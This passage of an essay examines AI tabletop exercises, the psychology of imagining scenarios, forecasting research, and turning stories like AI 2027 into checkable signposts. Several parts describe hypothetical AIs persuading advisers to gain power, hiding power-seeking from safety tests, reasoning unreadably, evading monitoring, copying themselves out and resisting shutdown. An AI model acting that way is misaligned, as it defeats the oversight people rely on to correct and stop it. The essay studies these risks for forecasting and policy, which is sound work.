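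When players disagree, an exercise can show what their disagreement depends on. For *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) ran six sessions of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the scenario, US intelligence agencies report that China will spend $200 billion to build AGI within a year. Then a leading American company announces that it has crossed what it considers the threshold for AGI and asks the government for help.

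Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American research or hold back Chinese research, while those who worried most about AI safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. They probably held these views before the exercise. But their recommendations also depended on whether the first country to build AGI would keep a lasting lead, and how long the government had to act. The players wanted officials to be able to assess quickly whether the lead would last. How long the government had depended on what each player meant by AGI, so some of their disagreement may have been about the definition.

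### The same gap in Europe

RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila ran exercises in the same format in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the scenario, which is about FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the government has publicly backed. Criminals use FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks, but if the government acts against the developer, it has to admit a mistake and damage a national champion. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable model that anyone can download and that has few safety restrictions, so putting pressure on the first developer no longer solves the problem.

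The officials spent part of the exercise debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem, when they could have been responding. They concluded that governments should agree in advance on what would count as a crisis. This is a good finding because the delay wasn't scripted. People who had only read about the need for thresholds might have agreed and given it no more thought.

They also wanted an independent way to evaluate the model, because the government had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks. Players in Two Moonshots and Robot Insurgency wanted much the same thing. A request that came up in three different scenarios and several countries is more convincing than one from a single session. The recommendation is probably right, but the exercises aren't strong evidence for it. All three scripts left players without reliable technical information, so they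 were likely to ask for some, and the UK AI Security Institute, which helped to develop the European exercise, itself evaluates AI models.

### Giving the AI a player

About 25 runs of the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise informed *AI 2027*, and the group has since used the exercise to explore other starting points. One player acts as the AI, and the others take roles such as governments, AI companies and the safety community. The AI player draws the AI's goals from a range of possibilities, some aligned with human interests, some misaligned and some mixed. Whether a particular game contains a dangerous AI is therefore partly luck, and how often games contain one depends on the possibilities the designers included.

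One participant played two versions of a tabletop exercise that differed mainly in which government was cautious. When an unusually competent and worried American government led an international pause, as in Plan A, the humans won easily. The AIs won easily when China's government was the competent and worried one and everyone else behaved as the players expected them to in reality.

The participant attributed this to bargaining power. If talks fail, America can carry on and probably win the race, at some risk of an AI takeover. China is therefore happy to accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. In the first game, China couldn't persuade Brazil to support a counterproposal to the American deal, because Brazil was afraid to oppose America. When China proposes the pause, it has nothing to offer an American government that doesn't care about the risk.

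This is closer to a controlled comparison than most results from these exercises, but each version was played only once. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly. The game also began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to change anyone's mind. Starting two years earlier might have led to a different outcome. The argument about bargaining power is still useful, because people can examine it without accepting the game's result.

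A smaller discovery came when missiles destroyed many of the world's data centres during the game. Taiwan became more important, because each month of its chip production was now a larger share of what remained. If the world's stock of chips equals 24 months of production and an attack destroys three-quarters of it, one month's output rises from about 4% of the stock to about 17%. People could do this calculation without a game, but they may not think of it until the data centres are destroyed in one.

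The participant also noticed that the companies' safety tests had missed the AI's desire for power. The tests checked for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided. Outsiders can investigate whether real companies' tests have the same flaw.

### What participants doubted

In the game, AIs became powerful early by persuading the people they advised. The participant, whose account is mostly favourable, wasn't sure real AIs would be so persuasive, which is one of the game's main assumptions. If they aren't, some of the AIs' victories came from a ruling about persuasion rather than from human mistakes.

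Another player found the format frustrating because they wanted to trust the simulation to respond accurately to creative strategies, but the game master only had time for quick guesses. This player had also tried a similar game that lasted an hour and a half, compared with more than six hours for the AI Futures Project's, and thought the shorter one had taught them about as much.

A third criticism was that the game should contain more than a few AI factions. A reader expected thousands or millions of AIs with different goals, since companies and customers give copies of the same model different instructions. Someone involved in the game replied that it did allow for many factions, but the largest five controlled around 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. Playing the game again wouldn't show which of them is right about the real future, because the designers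 choose how to distribute the computing power before it starts.

### Animal advocates test their own strategy

The exercise can also help a group outside AI policy examine its plans. Nineteen leaders of the animal movement met in Warsaw in September 2025 to play a version about animal welfare. They wanted to know whether their usual methods would work if AI advanced quickly and international tensions rose. In four rounds over three hours, they played governments, AI companies, meat producers, funders, the media and animal advocates.

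The scenario began in January 2029, when China was exporting an AI-controlled system for raising caged chickens to parts of Africa. Advocates campaigned against it there, but consumers cared more about cheap and plentiful chicken. In the first round, the American government banned cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells, and the ban held back alternatives for the rest of the game. Later, the government revoked the tax-exempt status of some advocacy groups and foundations.

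In one exercise, vegan employees at an AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in farming. The strike worked until the exercise's organizers announced that American companies had built AGI. That made the employees replaceable, and the government had them fired. Even if the rest of the scenario never happens, it shows a weakness in any plan that relies on sympathetic staff inside AI companies, because those staff have influence only while the company needs them.

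Participants left less confident in slow public campaigns and more interested in food security, which governments care about in a crisis. One said that the players representing animal organizations had been badly underprepared, and suggested using such games to test strategies once the movement had developed some. This seriously limits the result, because the campaigns that failed were improvised and a prepared plan might have done better.

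Participants were also struck that both runs of the animal-welfare game ended with animals sidelined by an escalating conflict between America and China. But the organizers had adapted the game from the AI Futures Project's exercise, which is about a race between those two countries, so the shared ending may have come from the game's design. The organizers said that next time they might make players spend more of their actions on animals.

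### Exercises by governments and companies

Several governments have also held exercises, though with less published detail. HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* covers the first such exercise by the US federal government. More than 50 experts from government and industry spent four hours responding to a security incident involving an AI system. The organizers held it to help them write a guide to sharing information and coordinating responses to such incidents.

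In spring 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, held a full-day exercise with the think tank CIGI. CIGI's report on the exercise, *AI National Security Scenarios*, urges governments to start assessing the most challenging scenarios immediately, but calls its findings preliminary.

SC Media's *Lawmakers simulate AI-backed cyberattack* describes an exercise in which members and staff of two US House committees faced a Taiwan crisis set in 2027, with AI-assisted attacks on American ports, railways and airports. The organizers chose these targets, and the players struggled to decide which networks to defend first and how to work with the companies that own them. RAND's players had similar trouble deciding which infrastructure to disconnect.

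AI companies hold much of the information these players lacked, and they are running exercises too. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* relayed an Axios report that Anthropic, OpenAI and others were privately rehearsing for a rogue AI that disrupts banking, communications or power. The rehearsals also covered how to educate Congress after a major incident. OpenAI confirmed that its teams work through a range of scenarios and said it doesn't treat them as inevitable. Comparing the companies' plans with the governments' would be useful, since each seems to be counting on the other's cooperation.

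### Whether the exercises change anything

Neither the Intelligence Rising paper nor the Robot Insurgency report describes a control group, a before-and-after measure of players' judgment, or a follow-up of their later decisions. RAND does ask players to reconsider their first response at the end of a session, but by then they know what caused the crisis, so any change may only reflect hindsight.

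The Intelligence Rising facilitators believe the game can greatly change what players think about AI. They call this an impression from talking to players during and after games. In 2024 they said a separate study using surveys and interviews was under way. That study could show whether players' beliefs changed, but to show that the game had improved their judgment, it would also need questions with known answers and a similar group who spent the time reading about AI instead.

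Following up on decisions would be harder, but there is now an opportunity to do it. Some of the people who played Robot Insurgency in 2025 were serving officials, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked another company. Researchers could ask officials who dealt with the attack what they did first, and whether those who had played the game acted differently.

Smith and colleagues say that future players of RAND's Robot Insurgency may receive some of the tools that earlier players wanted, such as a fast way to identify the attacker. The easiest experiment would be for RAND to assign groups at random to the old or new version and see whether the tools changed their decisions. Even eight sessions could reveal a large effect. Suppose four of the eight groups have the tools, and four groups decide to contact Beijing on the first day. If the tools made no difference, the chance that these would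 be the same four groups is 1 in 70.

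## What imagining scenarios does to probability judgments

An exercise can reveal a gap in a plan and still make its players' forecasts worse. After two hours of responding to a simulated rogue AI, a player may think such a crisis is more likely, even though RAND invented the scenario and the exercise gave no evidence of how likely it is. The new estimate could still be an improvement if the player had never thought about the problem before.

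Psychologists have found that imagining an event usually makes it seem more likely. The effect on accuracy is mixed. Working through detailed scenarios made some political experts worse at forecasting, while a short course in scenario methods made several hundred volunteers slightly better. But the course also taught people to keep their probabilities consistent, which may be why it helped.

### Why an imagined event seems more likely

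The simulation heuristic is judging an event's likelihood by how easily one can imagine it. This is often sensible, because an event that can happen in many ordinary ways is usually easy to imagine. It goes wrong when the event is easy to imagine for some other reason, such as a story one has just read about it.

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) describes asking 97 undergraduates before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning, and then to predict the result. Students who had imagined a Carter victory thought Carter more likely to win than students who had imagined a Ford victory did. Carter won, but this doesn't show that the exercise improved the students' predictions, since it could just as easily have made them all favour Ford.

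In a second experiment, 93 students imagined either a good or a bad season for the previous year's champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, one of the prestigious matches at the end of the season, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record. Perhaps people predict a record by thinking through the fixtures, while a bowl game is a single event they can picture.

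Carroll also asked some of the students to explain the event they had imagined, and this made no difference. Earlier researchers had thought explaining a hypothetical event makes it more believable by creating causal links. Carroll's result suggests that picturing the event can be enough. A concrete scenario gives readers both scenes to picture and a cause for each one.

How easily people think of examples can affect their judgments more than the examples themselves. People who had to recall 12 occasions on which they had been assertive rated themselves as less assertive than people who had to recall only six, because finding 12 was hard. A scenario writer could similarly mistake difficulty imagining an outcome for evidence that it is unlikely. The hopeful ending of *AI 2027* took several attempts, which might be a sign that good outcomes are unlikely, but might also mean that the writers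 had spent more of their careers thinking about how things go wrong.

### How separate futures add up to more than 100%

Subadditivity is the tendency for the judged probabilities of separate cases to add up to more than the judged probability of the whole. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed an explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They assume that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, and not to the events themselves. Each description A has some support, s(A), which is how strong the evidence for it seems. If either A or B must be true, but not both, the judged probability of A is

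P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

They also assume that a broad description seems to have less support than its parts do when someone lists them. If H covers two separate cases, H₁ and H₂, then

s(H) ≤ s(H₁ or H₂) ≤ s(H₁) + s(H₂).

Listing the cases, which psychologists call unpacking, can remind people of possibilities they had forgotten and draw their attention to ones they already knew about. In one experiment, people put the probability that an American would die of natural causes at 58%. Others judged the causes separately, giving 22% for heart attacks, 18% for cancer and 33% for all other natural causes, a total of 73%.

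The formula shows how much larger the error can be when somebody judges several futures one at a time. Suppose there are four possible futures and the evidence supports them equally, so each has a support of 1. Someone who gave full weight to the other three would judge each future to be 1 / (1 + 3) = 25% likely. But people tend to discount "some other future" because the description is vague. If it gets only half the support of the three futures it contains, each future seems 1 / (1 + 1.5) = 40% likely, and the four estimates add up to 160%.

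Experts do this too. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a 67-year-old heart attack patient to 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University. Each physician judged one of four outcomes, and their average estimates were:

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives for one to ten years | 55% |
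| Lives for more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

When Redelmeier and colleagues asked medical students about the same patient, one group put his chance of surviving the hospital stay at 78% and the other put his chance of dying there at 21%. These estimates add up to 99%, which shows that people don't simply overrate whatever they are asked about. When there are only two outcomes, people don't discount the alternative because it is as specific as the outcome in question.

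Telling people that their probabilities must add up to 100% doesn't solve the problem. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford a case of abdominal pain, told them that the patient had only one condition and reminded them that the total should be 100%. Doctors who saw two named diagnoses and "none of the above" gave gastroenteritis a 31% probability. Doctors whose list named three more diagnoses gave it 16%, although both groups' probabilities added up to 100%.

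The wording also affected what people would do. Medical students read about a woman with a fever and a headache. Of those given a description that mentioned only sinusitis as a possible cause, 20% recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% of those given one that also mentioned several more serious conditions. A list of AI disasters could affect a minister's decisions similarly. It might improve them if the minister had overlooked those disasters, but the length of the list isn't evidence that any of them will happen.

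Researching a set of competing possibilities can push the total probability people assign to them further above 100%. In *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997) told 115 people at Stanford that a student was majoring in one of four social sciences and had taken a particular course, then asked for the probability of each major. Only seven people gave totals of 100% or less. The totals were higher when the course was statistics or Western civilization, which suited all four majors, than when it was physics or French literature, which suited none of them especially well.

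A course that fits all four majors equally well doesn't show which one the student chose, so it shouldn't raise the total of their estimated probabilities. Koehler and colleagues suggest the total rises because people discount the alternatives more heavily when the possibility they are judging has strong support. Someone who spends months researching several AI scenarios could make the same error. Faster chips might make both an AI takeover and a Chinese lead easier to imagine, and the researcher could raise both estimates as a result. To decide between two futures, the researcher needs evidence that is more likely in one than in the other.

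More detail doesn't always raise an estimate, though. The psychologist Edward Wisniewski and his co-authors found that unpacking a category into unrepresentative examples could make the category seem less likely. Readers who first encounter AI risk through a bizarre story may therefore underestimate the risk. A scenario that included the strange details Yudkowsky and Soares expect from the real future could have this effect.

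### Tetlock's experts imagine the end of Canada

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting forecasts from political experts for his book *Expert Political Judgment*. Its main finding, according to Collins in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, was that "foxes", who combined many smaller ideas and doubted all of them, were more accurate than "hedgehogs", who applied one big idea to everything. This was partly because foxes were better at changing their minds. When an outcome surprised them, they moved their beliefs about 59% as far as the rules of probability required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs.

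Scenario exercises should therefore have helped, because they are supposed to make people more open-minded. Tetlock tried them on questions about whether Canada would break up and how the Japanese economy would do. For Canada, he split the question into many branches that combined election results, referendum results, economic downturns and how bitter the dispute became, and the experts gave a probability for each branch.

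The answers Tetlock's experts gave to the simple question had added up to about 100%. Their answers for the branches added up to 158% on average, and the foxes' total was 209%, according to Collins. This inconsistency is worse than the doctors' 164%, because each doctor judged only one outcome, while Tetlock's experts contradicted themselves.

*Mind Wide Open*, a blog post by the economist Bryan Caplan, quotes Tetlock's explanation. An expert begins with the abstract idea of Canada breaking up, then imagines Quebec leaving, the Maritime provinces staying with Ontario and Alberta drawing closer to the United States. "The images are vivid, the plotlines plausible", and it becomes tiring to keep the other possibilities in mind. Caplan reports that the exercise also led people to raise their estimates for events that didn't happen. The foxes who specialized in the subject were affected most,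 probably because they knew enough to make each scenario believable. Hedgehogs were affected much less because they dismissed any scenario that didn't fit their theory.

An obvious remedy is to divide every estimate by the total, so that the estimates add up to 100%. If an expert's probabilities add up to 158%, an estimate of 40% becomes 0.40 / 1.58 ≈ 25%. In the earlier example of four equally likely futures, this would also give almost exactly the right answer, because the discounting had inflated all four estimates by the same factor.

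Rescaling the estimates to total 100% doesn't work when imagining scenarios inflates some outcomes more than others. Suppose an expert starts with a 20% chance that Canada breaks up and an 80% chance that it stays together. After going through the branches, the expert's estimates add up to 60% for a break-up and 98% for staying together. Dividing by 1.58 turns these into 38% and 62%. The total is now correct, but the chance of a break-up has nearly doubled. This kind of lopsided result seems likely because there are many dramatic ways for a country to fall apart and few interesting ways for it to carry on as before.

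Tetlock's foxes had this problem. When they adjusted their probabilities to add up to 100%, they didn't return to their original forecasts, and their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, an Overcoming Bias post about Tetlock's book, also reports that the foxes' scores got worse while the hedgehogs' didn't change.

The accuracy result is weaker than it looks, because it depends on what happened in just two countries. In October 1995, Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty by 50.6% to 49.4%. If a few more had voted the other way, the experts who raised their estimates of a break-up might have looked right. The total of 158% would still have been wrong, because the probabilities should have added up to 100% whatever the result.

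### A randomized test with many questions

Tetlock later helped run a much larger test. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, began a forecasting tournament between five university groups, including Tetlock's Good Judgment Project. The project randomly assigned volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). Each course took about 45 minutes.

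Some volunteers worked alone, some worked alone but could see others' forecasts, and some worked in teams. Each of the nine combinations had about 177 people. The volunteers answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012, and could update their forecasts until a question closed. The first year's results cover 85 questions.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probabilities and what happened. Their version runs from 0, which is perfect, to 2, which is the worst. Someone who says an event is 90% likely scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

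Forecasters who received scenario training were more accurate than those who received no training (t = 3.25) but less accurate than those who received probability training (t = 2.23). The t value is the difference between two groups divided by the uncertainty in that difference. With groups this large, values above about 2 would rarely occur by chance. The table shows average Brier scores for the first year, at different stages of questions that stayed open for at least a month.

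| Forecasters and training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, none | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone, scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Alone, probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Saw others' forecasts, none | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Saw others' forecasts, scenario | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Saw others' forecasts, probability | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Team, none | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
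| Team, scenario | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Team, probability | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Averaged over the nine comparisons in the table, scenario training lowered the score by about 0.02 and probability training by about 0.05. Scenario training helped most in the first week, when teams with it scored 0.36 and untrained teams scored 0.42. In the last week, teams with scenario training did slightly worse than untrained teams, at 0.24 compared with 0.22. That gap could easily be chance, but it may also be that scenarios help people who haven't yet thought of the possibilities and distract teams that have discussed a question for weeks.

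The advantage of probability training over scenario training is less certain than the main result suggests. Among individual forecasters who answered more than 30 questions in the first year, scenario training improved scores by 11% and probability training by 10%. The project combined the two courses from the second year, so we can't separate their effects in later results.

The scenario course was also very different from Tetlock's exercise. It taught people to generate new futures, question their assumptions and consider the best and worst cases. But Mellers and colleagues report that it also warned them against predicting too much change, writing incoherent scenarios and giving probabilities that add up to more than 100%. These warnings address nearly everything that had gone wrong in the Canada forecasts. Because the trial tested the imaginative techniques and the warnings together,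 it doesn't show that writing a vivid story improves forecasts. The volunteers might have done just as well with only the warnings.

The probability course taught people to look for a reference class, a set of similar past cases, and to start from how often the event had happened in those cases. In the tournament's fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used. Forecasts that used reference classes were more accurate. The political principles, which included looking out for unlikely "wildcard" events, weren't associated with better forecasts. The forecasters chose which principles to use and when, so these results are only correlations, but they are consistent with the first-year table.

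Even good methods fail on individual questions. One question was whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the rate of such clashes in past four-month periods, and lowered their estimates as the months passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death with a piece of broken glass. Trained teams did worse on this question (1.44) than untrained people working alone (1.31). Those are about the scores that constant forecasts of 15% and 19% would have earned. This doesn't make the training bad, because a surprise like this mostly averages out over 85 questions, but with only Canada and Japan it could decide the result.

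### Wider ranges and worse sales forecasts

Many forecasts are ranges instead of probabilities. A forecaster's 90% ranges, such as one for the arrival date of AGI, should contain the true value nine times out of ten, but people usually make them too narrow. In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), Paul Schoemaker compared the ranges people gave before and after working with scenarios, and found that the scenarios tended to widen them.

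This is useful for someone who is overconfident, but a range can also be too wide. A forecast that AGI will arrive between next week and the year 3000 is probably right but too wide to be useful. Phadnis and colleagues found that investment experts didn't reliably become less confident after using several scenarios, so the effect may depend on what people are judging.

Paul Goodwin, Sinan Gönül and Dilek Önkal tested accuracy more directly in *When Providing Optimistic and Pessimistic Scenarios Can Be Detrimental to Judgmental Demand Forecasts and Production Decisions* (2019). Participants forecast the demand for a product and decided how much to make. Some saw only past sales, while others also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for the next period. Those who read the scenarios made less accurate forecasts and worse production decisions.

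The researchers' analysis suggests that people didn't balance the two stories. They tended to believe the optimistic scenario if the latest sales figure was above average and the pessimistic one if it was below, and to discount the other. The stories gave them a reason to treat a random fluctuation as the start of a trend. Someone who reads a fast and a slow AI scenario in the week an impressive new model comes out may do the same, and feel that they have considered both sides.

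### Explaining more than one outcome

Asking people to explain a second outcome can reduce their bias towards the first. In *Multiple Explanation* (1995), Edward Hirt and Keith Markman describe three experiments in which participants explained either one hypothetical outcome or two, and then judged how likely the outcomes were. Explaining only one biased participants towards it, and explaining a second removed that bias. The second outcome didn't have to be the opposite of the first, because explaining any plausible alternative led people to think of others on their own. Implausible alternatives worked less well.

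Support theory suggests why the amount of detail on each side matters. Suppose "an AI disaster" has support of 2 and "no disaster" has support of 8, so a disaster seems 20% likely. Someone then writes three detailed disaster stories, which doubles the support for a disaster to 4. The estimate rises to 4 / (4 + 8) ≈ 33%. If they also write equally detailed stories about things going well, and this doubles the support for "no disaster" to 16, the estimate returns to 4 / (4 + 16) = 20%.

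The calculation supports Redelmeier and colleagues' advice to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail, and their suggestion that unpacking the alternatives could reduce overconfidence, though real people's judgments won't follow it this neatly. It also counts against collections that describe thirty ways AI could kill everyone but include only one paragraph on how it might not.

This remedy has a limit, because each additional alternative is harder to think of. The people who recalled 12 examples of their own assertiveness judged themselves less assertive because recalling that many was hard. Similarly, a forecaster who has to write ten good outcomes for AI may run out after four and conclude that good outcomes are rare. Writing two or three believable alternatives may work better than forcing ten.

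### Asking language models for stories

Van Pham and Scott Cunningham (2024) tried something similar with language models in *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future When It Tells Stories Set in the Future About the Past*. They asked versions of ChatGPT whose training data ended in September 2021 about events in 2022, either directly or by requesting a story in which a character looks back on them. For example, the model might write a scene in which a family watches the Academy Awards and hears the winners. GPT-4 named the winners of several major awards much more reliably in the stories than in its direct answers.

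This doesn't necessarily mean storytelling improved the model's judgment. ChatGPT often avoided direct questions about the future, and asking for fiction may simply have got round this. Each awards category also has only a few well-known favourites, so a model can do well by naming them.

Later tests were less encouraging. Janna Lu (2025) compared language models with human forecasters on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and found that asking the models for a fictional narrative gave less accurate forecasts than asking them directly. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues tried 38 prompts on four models and found that most made almost no difference. Mentioning base rates helped slightly, as it had with people, but telling models to use Bayesian reasoning made their forecasts noticeably worse.

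Newer models have made this kind of comparison harder to interpret. Many of them write out long reasoning before they answer, and this can include several possible futures even when nobody asks for one, so asking them a direct question is no longer a test without scenarios. The 2024 result in particular may reflect how ChatGPT handled requests for predictions at the time more than any lasting benefit of stories.

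### Why the results differ

The apparent contradiction between Tetlock's exercise and the Good Judgment Project's course comes from a difference in the tasks. Tetlock's experts had to assign a probability to every branch, so subadditivity could arise at many points. The volunteers learned to think about different futures and then, after a warning about totals, gave one forecast for the whole question. A scenario writer can copy the second approach by using stories to look for causes and then estimating the probability of the outcome as a whole.

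The tournament's questions also stayed open for an average of 102 days, whereas questions about a country's survival take years to settle. Forecasters in the tournament could see their scores and learn from them. Forecasts of AI takeover are much more like the questions about survival, since nobody gets repeated feedback and there is no obvious reference class. Scenario training may therefore help less with AI risk than it did in the tournament.

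Where the scenarios come from also matters. The sales forecasters read stories that somebody else had written, which gave them little useful information beyond the sales figures. Writing a scenario can uncover a cause the writer had missed, which is a good reason for a forecaster to change their estimate. Kesten Green's role-players may have benefited in a similar way, because their opponents' decisions gave them information that thinking alone hadn't.

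Forecasters can check whether a scenario taught them something or only made an outcome more vivid. They can record a probability before and after working through it, then name the discovery that justifies any change. For example, learning that verification equipment takes two years to build is a reason to lower the chance of a treaty next year. If they lowered it only because the treaty's collapse now feels more real, their first estimate is probably better.

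A forecasting tournament could test this by randomly assigning people to four groups. One would write scenarios, another would learn to keep its probabilities consistent, a third would do both, and the last would do neither. If the first group did no better than the last, the gains in 2011 probably came mainly from the warnings about probability rather than the scenarios.

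## Turning a story into claims that can be checked

A scenario with dates can turn out to be wrong, which its defenders count as an advantage. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and his co-authors argue that concrete predictions "make it possible to evaluate years later who was right", especially if critics also put their disagreements on record. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland accepted that detail makes a story less likely to be true, but thought the specific hypotheses were worth it.

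This defence works only if somebody checks the claims, which is harder with a story than with a list of forecasts. Few sentences in *AI 2027* come with a probability, and many could turn out false without changing the ending. Forecasting researchers have found ways to extract the claims that matter, and graders have scored many of the predictions in Kokotajlo's two main scenarios. Both scenarios did well on the near future of AI, although *AI 2027* expected faster progress than there has been. The scores are much weaker evidence about whether AI will take over, because someone who thinks a takeover very unlikely could have predicted most of the same events.

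### Joining scenarios to forecasting questions

Scoblic and Tetlock (2020), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, proposed combining scenario planning with forecasting because each makes up for a weakness in the other. Their example of scenario planning was a RAND report that described four possible Chinas in 2050, ranging from triumphant to imploding. A government can't act on a range that wide without some idea of which future is coming. Forecasters can estimate the probability of narrow events well over the next year, but their accuracy falls towards random guessing three to five years ahead.

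Scoblic and Tetlock propose writing a cluster of short-term questions for each scenario. For the scenario of a triumphant China, they suggested asking whether China would control a particular Taiwanese-held island by the end of 2020, whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when its state television network would overtake Voice of America among African audiences. No single answer would show which scenario was unfolding. But if the forecasts for all the questions moved in the same direction, it would be time to reconsider the strategy. The forecasts can also move before any of the events happens, which gives an earlier warning.

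Each question has to pass the clairvoyance test, which means that someone who could see the future should be able to answer it without asking what it means. "Will I fall in love?" fails the test, while "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes. Precise wording matters because people who have imagined a future tend to notice signs that it is arriving. If they write down the signposts beforehand, including some that would count against the scenario, they will find it harder to reinterpret the news later.

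*Integrated Strategic Forecasting* (Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman) has since developed the proposal into a procedure for RAND and the forecasting site Metaculus. Analysts break each scenario into the forces driving it and the signals those forces would produce, then write questions about the signals. When an answer surprises them, they revise the scenario.

### Converting one step of *AI 2027*

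The first task is to find the steps that the ending depends on. In *AI 2027*, one candidate is the breakthrough of March 2027, when OpenBrain builds an AI that no longer has to write its reasoning out as text and instead reasons in long lists of numbers that people can't read. Kokotajlo and his co-authors say that if the systems that automate AI research still think in mostly honest English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story will be considerably more hopeful. J.D. Vance's election victory isn't such a step, because the AI systems could take over under another president.

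This step might become the dated question "Before 1 May 2027, will a leading AI company announce that its most capable model does most of its reasoning in a form people can't read?" The question still needs a list of leading companies and a rule for measuring "most". The answer also depends on what companies choose to announce. OpenBrain keeps its best models secret, so a "no" could mean either that nobody had built such a model or that somebody had but didn't announce it.

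A forecaster then gives the probability of a "yes" and the probability of the bad ending after each answer. Comparing the two conditional probabilities shows how much the step matters. If the chance of the bad ending is 10% after a "yes" and 9% after a "no", the question is hardly worth tracking, even if that part of the story is exciting.

### An example with numbers

Suppose a writer has a story in which an AI agent slips past its company's monitoring, copies itself to outside computers and eventually causes a disaster. The writer defines the disaster as at least $10 billion of damage by the end of 2030 from an AI that its developer can't shut down. One signpost is that, by the end of 2028, an agent keeps running for a week after its developer tries to stop it. The writer thinks this is 20% likely. The chance of disaster is 15% if it happens and 2.5% if it doesn't, so the overall chance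 is

0.20 × 15% + 0.80 × 2.5% = 3% + 2% = 5%.

The second term covers disasters that happen in some other way or with less warning. A writer who thought only about the story would leave this term out and get 3%.

The writer can now compare possible signposts by how much the answer would change the 5% estimate on average. The runaway agent signpost has a 20% chance of raising the estimate by 10 percentage points and an 80% chance of lowering it by 2.5, so the average size of the change is 4 points. The table gives the same calculation for three other signposts.

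| Signpost | Chance of "yes" | Chance of disaster after "yes" | Chance of disaster after "no" | Average movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent runs for a week after its developer tries to stop it, by end of 2028 | 20% | 15% | 2.5% | 4.0 points |
| Company admits that an agent evaded its monitoring for a week, by end of 2027 | 50% | 6.9% | 3.1% | 1.9 points |
| Agent takes control of a national power grid, by end of 2028 | 1% | 50% | 4.5% | 0.9 points |
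| New model beats a popular benchmark record, by end of 2027 | 50% | 5.1% | 4.9% | 0.1 points |

The power grid event is a poor signpost, though it would make the best scene in the story, because it will probably never happen and its absence is barely reassuring. The benchmark record is easy to check but is almost no evidence of whether the disaster will happen. Evaded monitoring is less informative than the runaway agent, but it can be checked a year earlier, when there is more time to act. All these figures are still the writer's guesses, but the arithmetic makes them consistent and lets other people object to a particular one.

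### Asking experts for the signposts

The Forecasting Research Institute tried a method like this on AI risk. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments). Each estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. They then looked for earlier events that were at least 10% likely and would change this estimate a lot. Most interviews followed one path of increasingly strong warning signs. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions.

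They turned the answers into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the outcome. For instance, one interviewee worried about AI systems gradually taking control of administration. The resulting question is whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will do any of several specific things, such as keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their view of extinction. McCaslin and colleagues used these estimates to calculate what share of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction the answer to each question would remove on average. They compared 13 of the new questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

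| Question | Source | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems take away people's rights or property | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Success of a major alignment project | Platforms | 0.28% |
| A computer passes a strict Turing test | Platforms | 0.27% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than every platform question. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = 0.025). For later dates they were 11 times as informative, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

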